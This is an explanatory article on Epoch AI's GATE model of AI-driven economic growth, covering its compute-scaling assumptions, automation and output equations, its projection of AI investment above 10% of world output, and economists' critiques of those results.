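# Epoch AI's GATE model and its projection of AI investment as a share of world output

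## The question, the basic terms and Epoch AI's 2024 study of AI scaling

GATE is a computer model of how artificial intelligence could change the world economy. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute that has tracked AI development since 2021, published it in March 2025. In the model's simulations, the world invests more than 10% of its output in AI well before AI can do all the work people do now. Epoch AI also keeps public databases on the computation behind leading models, on chips and data centers, and on what AI companies earn.

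Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, is about $110 trillion in GATE's starting year, so 1% of it is $1.1 trillion and 10% is $11 trillion. The question is whether AI investment could reach several percent of GWP, or tens of percent, before full automation, the point at which AI can do every task that people do for pay. Investors would have to put in the money while AI still did only part of that work, based on what they expected later systems to earn.

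Compute is the computing work used to build and run AI. Researchers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and write large totals in shorthand, so 2e29 means a 2 followed by 29 zeros. Training is the one-time computation that creates an AI model, and inference is the recurring computation that runs it. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so economists also use effective compute, which adjusts the raw count upward as software improves. The automated share is the fraction of work tasks that AI can do at a given time, whether or not employers have given it those tasks. AI investment means spending on AI hardware and on hardware and software research, though many published figures cover only chips and data centers.

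### How far training could physically grow

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether the necessary chips and electricity could exist, a narrower question than whether anyone would spend such sums. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4x a year, compared with 2x a year for mobile phone adoption at its fastest, in the 1980s. At 4x a year, the largest run would use about 2e29 FLOP by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took around 2e21 FLOP and its GPT-4, from 2023, around 2e25, so a 2e29 run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

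The researchers collected utilities' growth forecasts, chipmakers' expansion plans and estimates of how much text and video the internet holds. They projected each supply to 2030 and calculated the largest training run it would allow. They assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that a single company can obtain only 10% to 40% of the available chips or data-center power. Their ranges are 80% intervals, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true value falls outside them.

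| Constraint | Projected for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW) for one run spread across US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents (the H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip) | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments, or their equivalent in images and video) | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays as chips pass results to one another | 3e30 to 1e32 |

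Latency sets a limit because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time however many chips share the work. The range for data is the widest, mainly because nobody knows how much a language model gains from images and video. The researchers left out synthetic data, which is training data generated by AI models. Including it could raise the limit considerably.

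To estimate power needs, for example, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A 2e29 FLOP training run would be about 5,000 times larger than Llama's but need less than 5,000 times the power. Chips were becoming 1.28x more energy-efficient each year, which compounds to about 4x by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would halve the power needed again. Training runs were also getting 20% longer each year, so by 2030 a developer could spread the work over three times as many days.

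27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

The researchers round this to 6 GW. They estimate US data center capacity at about 40 GW in 2024 and 90 GW in 2030 if it grows 15% a year. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW of the 2030 total. The best-supplied AI company might hold a third of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of its share to one run. That comes to about 8 GW, a little more than the 6 GW needed. The researchers expected power to limit scaling first, followed by chip manufacturing, where the bottlenecks are advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

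The factor of 3 for longer runs is the least certain part of this calculation. If runs stay as long as Llama's 72 days, the requirement rises to about 17 GW, twice the central estimate of supply. In later work, Epoch AI attributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It warned that growth could slow after 2027 once runs stop lengthening, unless developers compensate with more chips.

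Power supply could also grow faster than utilities forecast, because their forecasts reflect the orders they expect and a customer with enough money could order more. Epoch AI estimates that power for a 2030 cluster would cost only about 40% as much as its chips, and builders can put up a gas plant in under two years. But new US power plants were waiting around five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines take about ten years to complete. Even so, the "physical" limit on power depends partly on how much customers will pay and how early they commit.

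### The case for spending trillions

Epoch AI's study does not fully analyze what developers will choose to pay for, but it does estimate the cost of the hardware. The chips for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost around $200 billion, or about 0.2% of gross world product. If the rest of the industry owned four times as many chips, the total would be $1 trillion, spent over several years.

Spending at the level of GATE's simulations would be much harder to supply. The study's figures imply that chips bought in 2030 will need roughly one kilowatt for every $9,000 of their price. If half of an $11 trillion annual budget went on such chips, they would need about 600 GW of new power in a single year. That is a rough calculation from the study's figures, not Epoch's own estimate. All the power plants in the United States have a combined capacity of about 1,200 GW, and the researchers thought that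 going much beyond 100 GW for AI would take unprecedented effort. The study supports the view that training runs could be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030, but nothing in its supply data suggests that the world could absorb AI hardware worth 5% or 10% of GWP a year by then.

Late in the study, Epoch AI briefly made an economic case for investing trillions of dollars in AI. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. If developers could build AI that effectively substitutes for human labor, Epoch AI reasoned, capturing even a fraction of that would justify the investment, even without faster growth. The return could be larger still, since standard growth models predict that growth could speed up tenfold or more once AI replaces most or all labor.

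To illustrate the size of the incentive with numbers that are not Epoch's, suppose the owners of fully automated AI would capture $50 trillion a year. Bringing full automation forward by six months would then be worth about $25 trillion to them, before discounting. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $25 trillion that arrives in 20 years is worth a little over $9 trillion today, which is still far more than anyone has proposed to spend on a cluster.

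Most of this gain would be a transfer from workers to the owners of AI. If AI did exactly the work people do now, at almost no cost, world output would stay the same and the wages would go to the AI's owners. The world as a whole would gain only the free time of the people who lost their pay. Apart from that free time, society gains only the extra output AI produces. If full automation at first added 10% to GWP, getting it six months sooner would be worth $5.5 trillion to the world and $25 trillion to the owners. The private gain can therefore attract more investment than the social gain would justify. But if several companies sell equally good AI, the owners gain less, because competition pushes prices down towards cost and customers keep much of the gain.

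So the $60 trillion figure is relevant to what companies might do in a race, but it gives little support to GATE's result, because GATE's simulations set investment according to everyone's welfare rather than AI owners' profit.

An appendix to the 2024 study comes closer to the social question. There Epoch AI supposed that people consume a constant amount c each year until massive automation arrives in year T, and that consumption is infinite afterwards. With a discount factor β and a parameter γ for how quickly extra consumption loses its value, lifetime welfare is

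V = −c^(−γ) × (1 − β^(T+1)) / (1 − β)

V is negative and moves towards zero as consumption rises or T gets closer. Setting V equal for two arrival dates gives the consumption people would sacrifice to have the earlier one. With a 2% discount rate and γ = 1, people would give up 26% of their consumption every year until automation arrives to have it in 20 years instead of 30. For the United States, that is around $4.7 trillion a year. The researchers call the assumptions aggressive, and the result depends mostly on the assumption of infinite consumption for everybody. The figure is the most that people would be willing to pay. The calculation doesn't show whether spending that much would bring automation forward by ten years or by one, which depends on how AI responds to investment.

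Epoch AI returned to the value of automation in 2025 with *AI in 2030*, a longer report commissioned by Google DeepMind. The report measures that value by extra output, which is the better measure for society. About 34% of US work tasks can be done remotely. If AI doubled output in a tenth of those tasks, GDP would rise by 1% to 2%. Doubling output in half of them would raise GDP by 6% to 10%. The gains are smaller than the share of tasks affected because tasks depend on one another. For example, a software company that doubles its programming but not its sales effort will not double its revenue.

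Applied to the whole world, those gains come to $1.1 to $2.2 trillion a year in the first case and $6.6 to $11 trillion in the second. These estimates are generous because poorer countries have fewer remote jobs. Gains of that size are ample reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and probably more. But spending 10% of GWP every year would use up even the larger gain, so investment on that scale makes sense only to someone who expects much fuller automation to follow. The 2025 report mentions GATE in one sentence, as a reason investment could exceed the trend. The report's own baseline is a training cluster costing about $200 billion.

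### Where the projections stand in late 2026

In 2024 the researchers expected single campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and the low end of that range has been reached four years early. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest site in November 2026 is the New Carlisle campus that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, with about 1.04 GW for computing hardware alone, or roughly 1.2 GW with cooling and other overhead. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW for computing hardware in 2028, or about 2.7 GW including overhead. Such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five. No tracked project comes near 5 GW, but this is weak evidence about 2030, because the list includes only sites where construction has begun, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates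 that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build.

Epoch AI's estimate of the power a frontier training run will need has gone up. In 2024 it was 6 GW for a run of 2e29 FLOP. A year later Epoch AI projected about 10 GW for a run of 1e29 FLOP, nearly twice the power for half the compute. The later figure extends the historical trend in power use and isn't calculated step by step. But the gap in power relative to compute is about as large as the factor of 3 for longer runs, and the 2025 report cites signs that run lengths have settled at around two months. Even so, power had become less of a worry. In the report's summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI judged power unlikely to hold back scaling before 2028 and the problem solvable after that, because developers can add solar power with batteries or off-grid gas and split a run across several sites. The full report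 names continued investment as the largest uncertainty.

Chip supply is growing in line with the 2024 study's projection. The study projected that chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that each new chip would improve by 44% a year, which together imply that the computing power sold would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. By Epoch AI's count, it has grown 2.5x a year since 2024.

Training compute is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 5x a year since 2020, slightly faster than the 2024 study assumed. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used about 5e26 FLOP. That was well above the study's projection for 2025 but is slightly below the roughly 6e26 FLOP it implies for 2026. If nobody has done a larger run, training compute will have to grow about 4.5x a year from now to reach 2e29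 FLOP by the end of 2030.

Somebody may well have done so, but the leading companies no longer disclose their training compute, and outside estimates are loose. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP and labels the estimate "speculative". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had gone substantially beyond OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it was extremely uncertain.

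Growth in compute did pause for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, gives two reasons: OpenAI would have had to tie up around half of its chips for three months to do a run of 1e27 FLOP, and training models to reason offered similar gains for far less money. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that the next pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would probably not come until 2027.

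The companies' total compute kept growing during this period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025. It could grow faster than the world's supply of chips because the five best-equipped developers together still used less than half of that supply at the end of 2025, which left room to take a larger share. That room could run out within a few years. According to the paper, growth of 4x a year would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base already approaching 1% of GWP. This would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

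## How the GATE model turns investment into automation and output

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the feedback between AI investment and economic growth. Investment pays for AI hardware and research, which raise the world's effective compute. Some of that compute trains more capable AI, which raises the share of tasks that are automated, and the rest runs AI systems as "digital workers". Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into AI. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment and technical progress instead of taking them as given.

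### What the planner chooses

A social planner, an imagined single decision-maker for the whole world, makes every choice in GATE. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary equipment and buildings, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also splits effective compute between training and inference. The best plan is the sequence of yearly choices that gives the highest value of

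W = ∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person in year t, β is the discount rate and g is population growth, 0.25% a year. The relative risk aversion η sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Epoch AI sets β at 5% and η at 1.45 in its documentation for the model. With these values, a gain in welfare 20 years from now counts a little under 40% as much as the same gain today. Someone whose consumption has doubled gains only 37% as much welfare from one more dollar as they did before. Even infinite consumption would add only 3.7 times as much welfare as a doubling, so the planner cares a lot about how soon automation arrives and much less about whether it makes people a hundred or a thousand times richer.

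The discount rate probably makes the planner less patient than it should be. Epoch took 5% from the range of 3% to 7% that developed countries use to weigh the future costs and benefits of public projects. Those rates already account for people being richer later and valuing an extra dollar less. GATE also adjusts for this separately through η, which double-counts it. A lower β would favor more investment in AI now.

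By default, the planner in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also knows in advance that full automation is possible and how much compute each step of automation will take. So when the planner invests more than 10% of GWP, it has foresight that real investors lack.

### From money to effective compute

GATE calculates effective compute by multiplying the physical stock of computing power, in FLOP a year, by software efficiency, which starts at 1. Better chip designs improve only new purchases, unlike better algorithms, which also improve the chips already in use. GATE removes 30% of the stock each year to account for chips wearing out. Epoch derived this rate from failures among the 18,688 graphics chips in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

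| | Hardware research | Software research |
|---|---|---|
| What it improves | FLOP a year per dollar | Effective FLOP per FLOP |
| Which compute benefits | New purchases only | The whole stock |
| Spending at the start | $100 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Improvement at the start | 27.5% a year | 70% a year |
| Most it can ever improve | 100,000 times | 10,000 times |

More money speeds up research only a little. The rate of improvement rises with spending to the power 0.14, so spending ten times as much on software research would raise the starting rate from 70% a year to about 97%. Epoch bases the 0.14 loosely on data from Stockfish, a chess program, because no other software had records nearly as good. Improvement also gets harder as efficiency rises, and slows further as efficiency nears its ceiling. The ceiling alone halves the rate of software progress once software is 100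 times as efficient as at the start.

Research in GATE uses money but no compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model for Epoch, pointed out that it leaves out the compute AI developers use for experiments. Greenblatt also couldn't tell how the model accounted for more capable AI speeding up research. In GATE, more capable AI speeds up research only indirectly, by raising output and therefore the money available for research.

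Buying hardware gets expensive when the planner tries to do it quickly. GATE represents this with an equation for adjustment costs:

I = Q / (χaH) × [(1 + aiH/Q)^χ − 1]

I is the money spent, and i is what the same chips would cost at the ordinary price. Q is the existing stock of compute and H is the compute a dollar buys at that price, so iH/Q is the year's expansion as a multiple of the stock. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs climb, and the timescale a sets how soon they start to climb. A small purchase costs roughly the ordinary price. Because χ is 4 by default, the cost of a very large purchase grows with nearly the fourth power of the expansion.

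The default for a is two years, which is about how long chip factories take to build. VerWey (2021) found averages of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, across 635 such projects. Epoch set the exponent without measurements, starting from 2, the value economists commonly use for ordinary equipment, and assuming that chips are much harder to scale up. Ben Golub, an economist who also reviewed GATE for Epoch, called its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial but valued them as "a starting point to argue about".

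Two purchases show how steep the costs are. The arithmetic is not Epoch's, but it uses the default starting values: a stock of 1e28 FLOP a year and 1e18 FLOP a year per dollar. The first purchase is $200 billion, GATE's starting level of compute investment, which Epoch based on spending of about $50 billion a quarter by major AI companies in 2024. The second is $25 trillion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives that as the sum GATE finds optimal to invest in AI today, and calls the result dubious. If all the money goes on hardware and x stands for the expansion, then

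$200 billion = $1.25 billion × [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1], so x ≈ 1.3

$25 trillion = $1.25 billion × [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1], so x ≈ 5.4

Spending 125 times as much buys about four times the expansion. The last dollar's worth of chips costs about $45 at the lower level of spending and about $1,700 at the higher level.

The starting values don't fit together well. At the ordinary price, the starting stock of 1e28 FLOP a year is worth only $10 billion, while purchases are $200 billion a year, so adjustment costs take up 94% of the money in the first year. Epoch had cut outside estimates of the world's stock tenfold because much of that hardware would not be available for AI. With the uncut figure of 1e29, $200 billion would add about half the existing stock, and $25 trillion would add 2.8 times the existing stock. Adjustment costs would still be steep, but 125 times the money would then buy five or six times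 the expansion.

The planner may still want to spend heavily early on, because the cost of a purchase depends on its size relative to the existing stock. After wear, the $200 billion purchase roughly doubles the stock, so buying the same number of chips the next year would cost only about $66 billion. Each expansion makes the next one cheaper, and no other limit on hardware in GATE matters for decades. The model's cap on total compute, which is based on how much heat the Earth can shed, is 20 billion times the starting stock.

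### From training to the automated share

GATE lines up all the tasks people do for pay in order of how much effective compute AI needs to learn them, without specifying which tasks come first. The automated share f depends on C, the effective compute of the largest training run after an adjustment for inference:

- f = 0.1 when C is below C₀
- f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀) when C is between C₀ and C₁
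- f = 1 when C is above C₁

Between the two thresholds, C₀ and C₁, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks. By default, C₀ is about 10^30.56 FLOP and C₁ is 10^36.5 FLOP, so each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points to the automated share.

The adjustment for inference reflects the fact that a model can do harder tasks if it runs for longer, for example by reasoning at length or trying many answers and keeping the best. In GATE, 100 times as much inference makes up for a training run that is 10 times too small. In symbols,

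C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is the size of the training run, ι is the increase in inference, and m is 2. The increase cannot exceed 100,000 times, so inference can stretch a training run by a factor of at most 10^2.5, or about 316.

Epoch's 2024 estimate of the largest feasible run in 2030, 2e29 FLOP, makes a useful test. This calculation is again not Epoch's own. Stretched by 316, the run counts as 6.3e31 FLOP, or 10^31.8. That is 1.24 of the 5.94 tenfold steps from C₀ to C₁, so

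f = 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.24 / 5.94 ≈ 0.29

Such a run would therefore let AI do about 29% of tasks, before any gains in software. Tenfold better software would raise the share to about 44%. Without the extra inference, the run would fall short of C₀ and the share would stay at 10%.

This result depends heavily on C₁, which comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on transformative AI (TAI). According to Epoch AI's visual guide to the report, Cotra treated compute as the main bottleneck and estimated how much TAI would need through comparisons with the human brain, the learning a person does in a lifetime, and evolution. These estimates differ widely, and GATE accepts values from 1e33 to 1e41 FLOP. With the other defaults unchanged, the 2e29 run would automate about 73% of tasks if C₁ were 1e33, and nothing beyond the first 10% if it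 were 1e41.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox compared Cotra's forecast with real data in 2025 and found that it had underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. GATE avoids that error because it takes only the training requirement from Cotra and makes its own calculation of compute growth.

The lower threshold, C₀, comes from a parameter called the FLOP gap fraction. The largest known training run when Epoch built the model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5e25 FLOP, which is 10.8 tenfold steps below C₁. The default fraction of 0.55 means automation advances over the last 55% of those steps. Epoch had only weak evidence for this value, reasoning that other researchers expected AI to be able to automate a good deal within a decade, and that ten years of growth on trend would bring training runs to about 10^30.5 FLOP.

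The idea of a FLOP gap comes from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In GATE, automating all tasks takes about 190,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them, so automation spreads more gradually than under Davidson's estimate.

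Epoch got the starting share of 10% by matching the model's spending on running AI to the world's actual spending on it, not by counting tasks. The share stays at 10% until a training run reaches about 1.1e28 effective FLOP. Even with two years of software progress at GATE's starting rate, the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 would count as only about 1.4e27 effective FLOP. So the defaults imply that AI trained on that scale can't do any task that AI couldn't do at the start of 2025. That is hard to believe, because AI has taken on a good deal of programming since then. Either C₀ is too high or automation starts less abruptly than the formula assumes.

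According to Epoch AI, the parameters that matter most to the model's results are the training requirement, the FLOP gap fraction, and the returns to hardware and software research.

### From digital workers to output

The planner still has to pay to run AI on the tasks it can do. One digital worker is the amount of AI that does as much of a task as one person. The compute needed to run one for a year on task i, where i goes from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest, is

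R = 10^(15 + 9i) × max(1, Cᵢ/C_T)^2

The first factor is the compute needed to run a task after a large enough training run. Epoch set the easiest task at 10^15 FLOP a year, roughly what a program from the 1990s needed to read 20 printed characters a second. It set the hardest at 10^24, somewhat above an estimate of the computation in a human brain. At those rates, the starting stock of compute could run 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task or 10,000 on the hardest, once AI had learned the task.

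The second factor applies when the training run uses less compute than Cᵢ, the amount task i requires, and extra inference compute has to make up the difference. For the hardest tasks that the 2e29 FLOP run can automate, this factor multiplies the inference compute needed by 100,000, to about 4e22 FLOP a year. That is more than an H100 chip can do in a year, and the hardware to supply it costs about $39,000 at the starting price. A training run ten times larger would cut the inference compute for those same tasks by a factor of 100.

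The planner must divide compute between training and running digital workers. Training allows AI to do new tasks and reduces the compute each digital worker needs for difficult tasks, but it leaves less compute to run digital workers today.

Digital workers and people together make up effective labor, E, which combines with ordinary equipment and buildings, K, to produce output:

Y = A × K^0.35 × E^0.65

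E = (∫₀¹ xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of work that people and digital workers do on task i, though only people work on tasks that haven't been automated. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks. The substitution parameter ρ is −0.65, and because it is negative, a surplus of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Epoch took this value from roughly the middle of the estimates in Knoblach and colleagues (2019), which measure how well capital substitutes for labor rather than how well one task substitutes for another.

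Suppose there were unlimited digital workers for every automated task and people shared out the remaining tasks evenly. With the same equipment, and compared with an economy without any digital workers, these equations give the following limits on output:

| Automated share | Highest possible output |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.75 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times |
| 90% | 45 times |
| 99% | 2,000 times |

Automating the first half of all tasks can at most triple output, but going from 90% to 99% can multiply it more than fortyfold. Because most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, the planner has a strong reason to keep investing while AI does only part of the work. Actual output in the model stays below these limits because compute is scarce, though the planner can raise the limits by adding capital (K).

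A stands for productivity from everything else, such as better medicines or management, and GATE holds it constant. This leaves out ordinary technical progress and any discoveries AI might make outside its own hardware and software, so the projected growth is probably too slow.

Once AI can do every task, the number of people no longer limits output. The planner can add labor by buying compute, just as it can buy more equipment, and doubling both doubles output. Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly from around this point. For example, the planner stops training AI because the model contains only tasks that people can do.

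## What the simulations project and which assumptions produce it

In GATE's simulations the planner starts spending heavily on AI at once, and Epoch AI has published several figures for this spending. Its March 2025 announcement of the model said that investment in chip factories, data centers and other computing hardware may exceed 10% of GWP, about 50 times the level at the time. Among the caveats, Epoch AI gave a higher figure for the default run, which uses its standard values and none of the optional frictions. In that run the planner immediately puts 20% of GWP into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. That June, in *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who had both worked on GATE, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP.

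Hardware investment alone can exceed 10% of world output, while the 20% and 24% figures are for total AI investment at the start of the default run. Epoch AI doesn't explain the gap between 20% and 24%. Part of it may come from the starting output used, because Epoch's paper lists both $105 trillion and $110 trillion, and $25 trillion is 24% of the first but 23% of the second. GATE also finds the best plan by numerical search, which Epoch warns can produce errors.

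The planner spends this money before AI adds much to output, diverting a large part of it from investment in ordinary equipment and buildings. It has no investors to repay, so it needs no revenue and only compares the consumption people lose now with the consumption they gain later. This welfare formula explains the spending better than the $50 trillion a year that workers earn, which Potlogea and Ho point to, because most of that sum would be a transfer to AI's owners and the planner ignores transfers.

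Consumption is about 73% of GWP today, so if the planner took the whole 24% of GWP out of consumption, people would consume a third less for a year. Under the default values, that loss is about as large as the gain from doubling everyone's consumption for one year, six years from now (this calculation is not Epoch's). The sacrifice is therefore worth making if it brings a doubling of consumption forward by a year and that doubling is less than about six years away. The default run meets this condition because output soon grows fast enough to double in under four years, so the investment result depends on the growth result.

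### Growth while AI does only part of the work

World output has been growing about 3% a year, but in GATE's default run it grows 23% in 2027. Growth can pass 20% a year when only 30% of tasks are automated, and it becomes explosive, meaning above 30% a year, when 50% to 70% are. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth from full automation but were surprised to see such large effects long before that point.

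A formula for the limits on output shows why partial automation is worth so much in GATE. With unlimited digital workers for the automated share of tasks, f, a fixed amount of equipment and the default values, output is multiplied by

- (1 − f)^(−1.65) if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks
- (1 − f)^(−1) if they cannot move

When f is 30%, output is 1.8 times as high if workers move and 1.4 times as high if they can't.

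How fast output grows depends on how quickly f, the share of tasks automated, rises. If workers can move to other tasks, raising f from GATE's starting value of 10% to 30% raises the limit on output by 51%. That is growth of 23% a year if the rise takes two years, or 2% a year if it takes 20. If f rises by eight percentage points a year, the formula gives growth of about 21% a year when f is around 30%, and 30% when f is around 50%. These rates are close to GATE's results, but partly by luck, because the formula leaves out the full model's scarce compute and growth in equipment.

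Eight points a year is much faster than past automation. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that automation changed about 10% of the task content of production between 1987 and 2017, or about a third of a point a year.

GATE's pace comes partly from the planner's spending. If the planner puts $25 trillion into hardware in each of 2025 and 2026, the stock of compute grows about 26-fold, even after adjustment costs, and better software nearly triples what each chip can do. In GATE, all the world's training compute goes into one continuous training run. If half of the enlarged stock goes into that run during 2027, AI can do about 33% of tasks. With spending of only $200 billion a year, the same rough calculation gives 20%, still a historic jump. Even without a spending boom, the planner can devote half the world's compute to training, whereas the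 largest run at the start of the simulation used about 0.5% of a year's supply.

### The optional frictions

Potlogea and Ho think the default growth figures are far too aggressive and 23% growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. Epoch built three optional frictions into GATE to see what would lower the projected growth.

One of them, the R&D wedge, accounts for companies capturing only part of the value of their research. It divides research spending by a fixed number, which Potlogea and Ho set at 10, so a dollar of research has the effect of ten cents. This is a harsh way to represent the problem, because it lowers the benefit to society as well as to the company. The wedge alone barely changes initial investment, probably because it doesn't apply to hardware purchases and because research progress in GATE responds only weakly to spending. A tenfold cut in research spending slows progress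 by about 28%.

Investor uncertainty matters more. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner begins with a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it will eventually do them all. Together, the wedge and this uncertainty reduce initial investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. Once AI passes 30% of tasks, the planner knows that full automation is possible and the uncertainty ends. The test therefore covers investors' doubts only when AI does pass that point, and leaves out the case in which it stalls.

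The remaining friction stops workers from changing tasks at all. With all three frictions switched on, GWP still grows 12% a year when the automated share is 40%, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. By the formula for workers who can't move, 12% growth at a 40% share implies that the automated share is rising by about seven percentage points a year, nearly as fast as in the default run. The frictions seem to reduce how much each step of automation adds to output much more than they slow automation down.

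Potlogea and Ho left the frictions off by default because they didn't want to force the model toward a particular answer. That is a fair reason, but as a result, GATE's best-known numbers come from a version its developers find implausible.

### How quickly AI takes over tasks

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed GATE on their podcast, in Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. They were more doubtful that output would follow so soon than that AI could advance quickly. They also objected to the curve that converts compute into automation, which Benzell considered arbitrary. When Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that the results depended so much on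 a number whose right value nobody knows.

A one-year delay is small, though, and Benzell objected that no permitted setting eliminated the surge. Even with the most pessimistic values the website accepted, the model projected 10% growth in world output in 2030. Benzell argued that a useful model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff.

Epoch AI says that it chose the curve for simplicity and that GATE would work with any other. Users can also cap automation at, say, 80% of tasks, and Epoch AI reports that the results up to that point generally look similar. But the cap doesn't address Benzell and Fradkin's doubts about how soon automation would begin and how fast it would spread, because it only changes where automation ends.

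Fradkin also questioned whether enough compute guarantees automation. Developers might take years to find the right algorithms, and companies often spend years reorganizing around a new technology before their output rises. GATE has neither delay, so AI can do a task and the planner can put it to work as soon as there is enough compute. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy. This omission affects the 2027 forecast most directly, because in the multiplier calculation the same amount of automation produces 23% growth or 2% growth depending on how long it takes.

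### How tightly tasks depend on one another

GATE uses one value of ρ for every pair of tasks, so in the model, trimming a hedge depends on pouring a latte as much as on any other task. Benzell found it absurd to try estimating such a number. Many pairs of tasks can probably substitute for each other, but Benzell thought the few that can't would hold the economy back. Benzell therefore advised users to choose a value of ρ further below zero.

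In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub objects that GATE keeps ρ constant. For example, AI that does routine work might at first make experienced workers more valuable, then later supervise or replace them. Golub thought GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy, though he didn't recommend adding such variation to the current model. Epoch accepts that a single constant ρ is a considerable simplification.

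Potlogea and Ho reply that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration within the first five years. The multiplier formula suggests that this depends on whether displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. At ρ = −5, the tightest setting GATE allows, automating 30% of tasks still raises output by up to 32% if they can move, but by only 5% if they can't. With the automated share rising eight points a year, growth would be about 9% a year in the first case and under 2% in the second. Tight bottlenecks and immobile workers could therefore prevent the acceleration together, even though either alone may not. Potlogea and Ho's test with all the frictions doesn't cover this combination, because it kept ρ at its default.

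Golub also wanted Epoch to discuss new tasks, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs. If people keep finding work that only they can do, full automation will take longer. Epoch acknowledges the omission. There is a reasonable case for a fixed list of tasks, however. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use one in their growth model and treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a GPS-guided tractor. They add that when tasks depend on one another, an extra task can reduce output because it can hold up production.

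### Robots

The tasks GATE automates include mining, cleaning and surgery, but its planner never has to build robots to do them. Benzell argued that full automation would require replacing nearly all of today's equipment with different equipment. Fradkin compared this with electric cars, which are still far from replacing the whole fleet. Epoch AI made the same criticism in its announcement, citing the immediate spending of 20% of gross world product as an example of the unrealistic results that GATE's omissions can produce. Epoch left robots out because it had no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or how robots would perform them.

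The multiplier gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If AI did the 34% or so of US work tasks that people can do remotely, and no physical work, output could at most double, even if every displaced office worker found physical work to do. Doubling over ten years would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth. Growth would then slow until robots could do physical work, and the planner would have less reason to invest a fifth of world output in AI right away.

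Whether physical work limits growth permanently depends on what robots cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers two cases. If compute is limited, people can keep some jobs simply because automating them costs too much. If compute is unlimited, human work persists only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of compute. That is a much stronger condition, so a lack of robots is a better argument for delayed growth than for a permanent ceiling on it.

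### Research and technology that GATE leaves out

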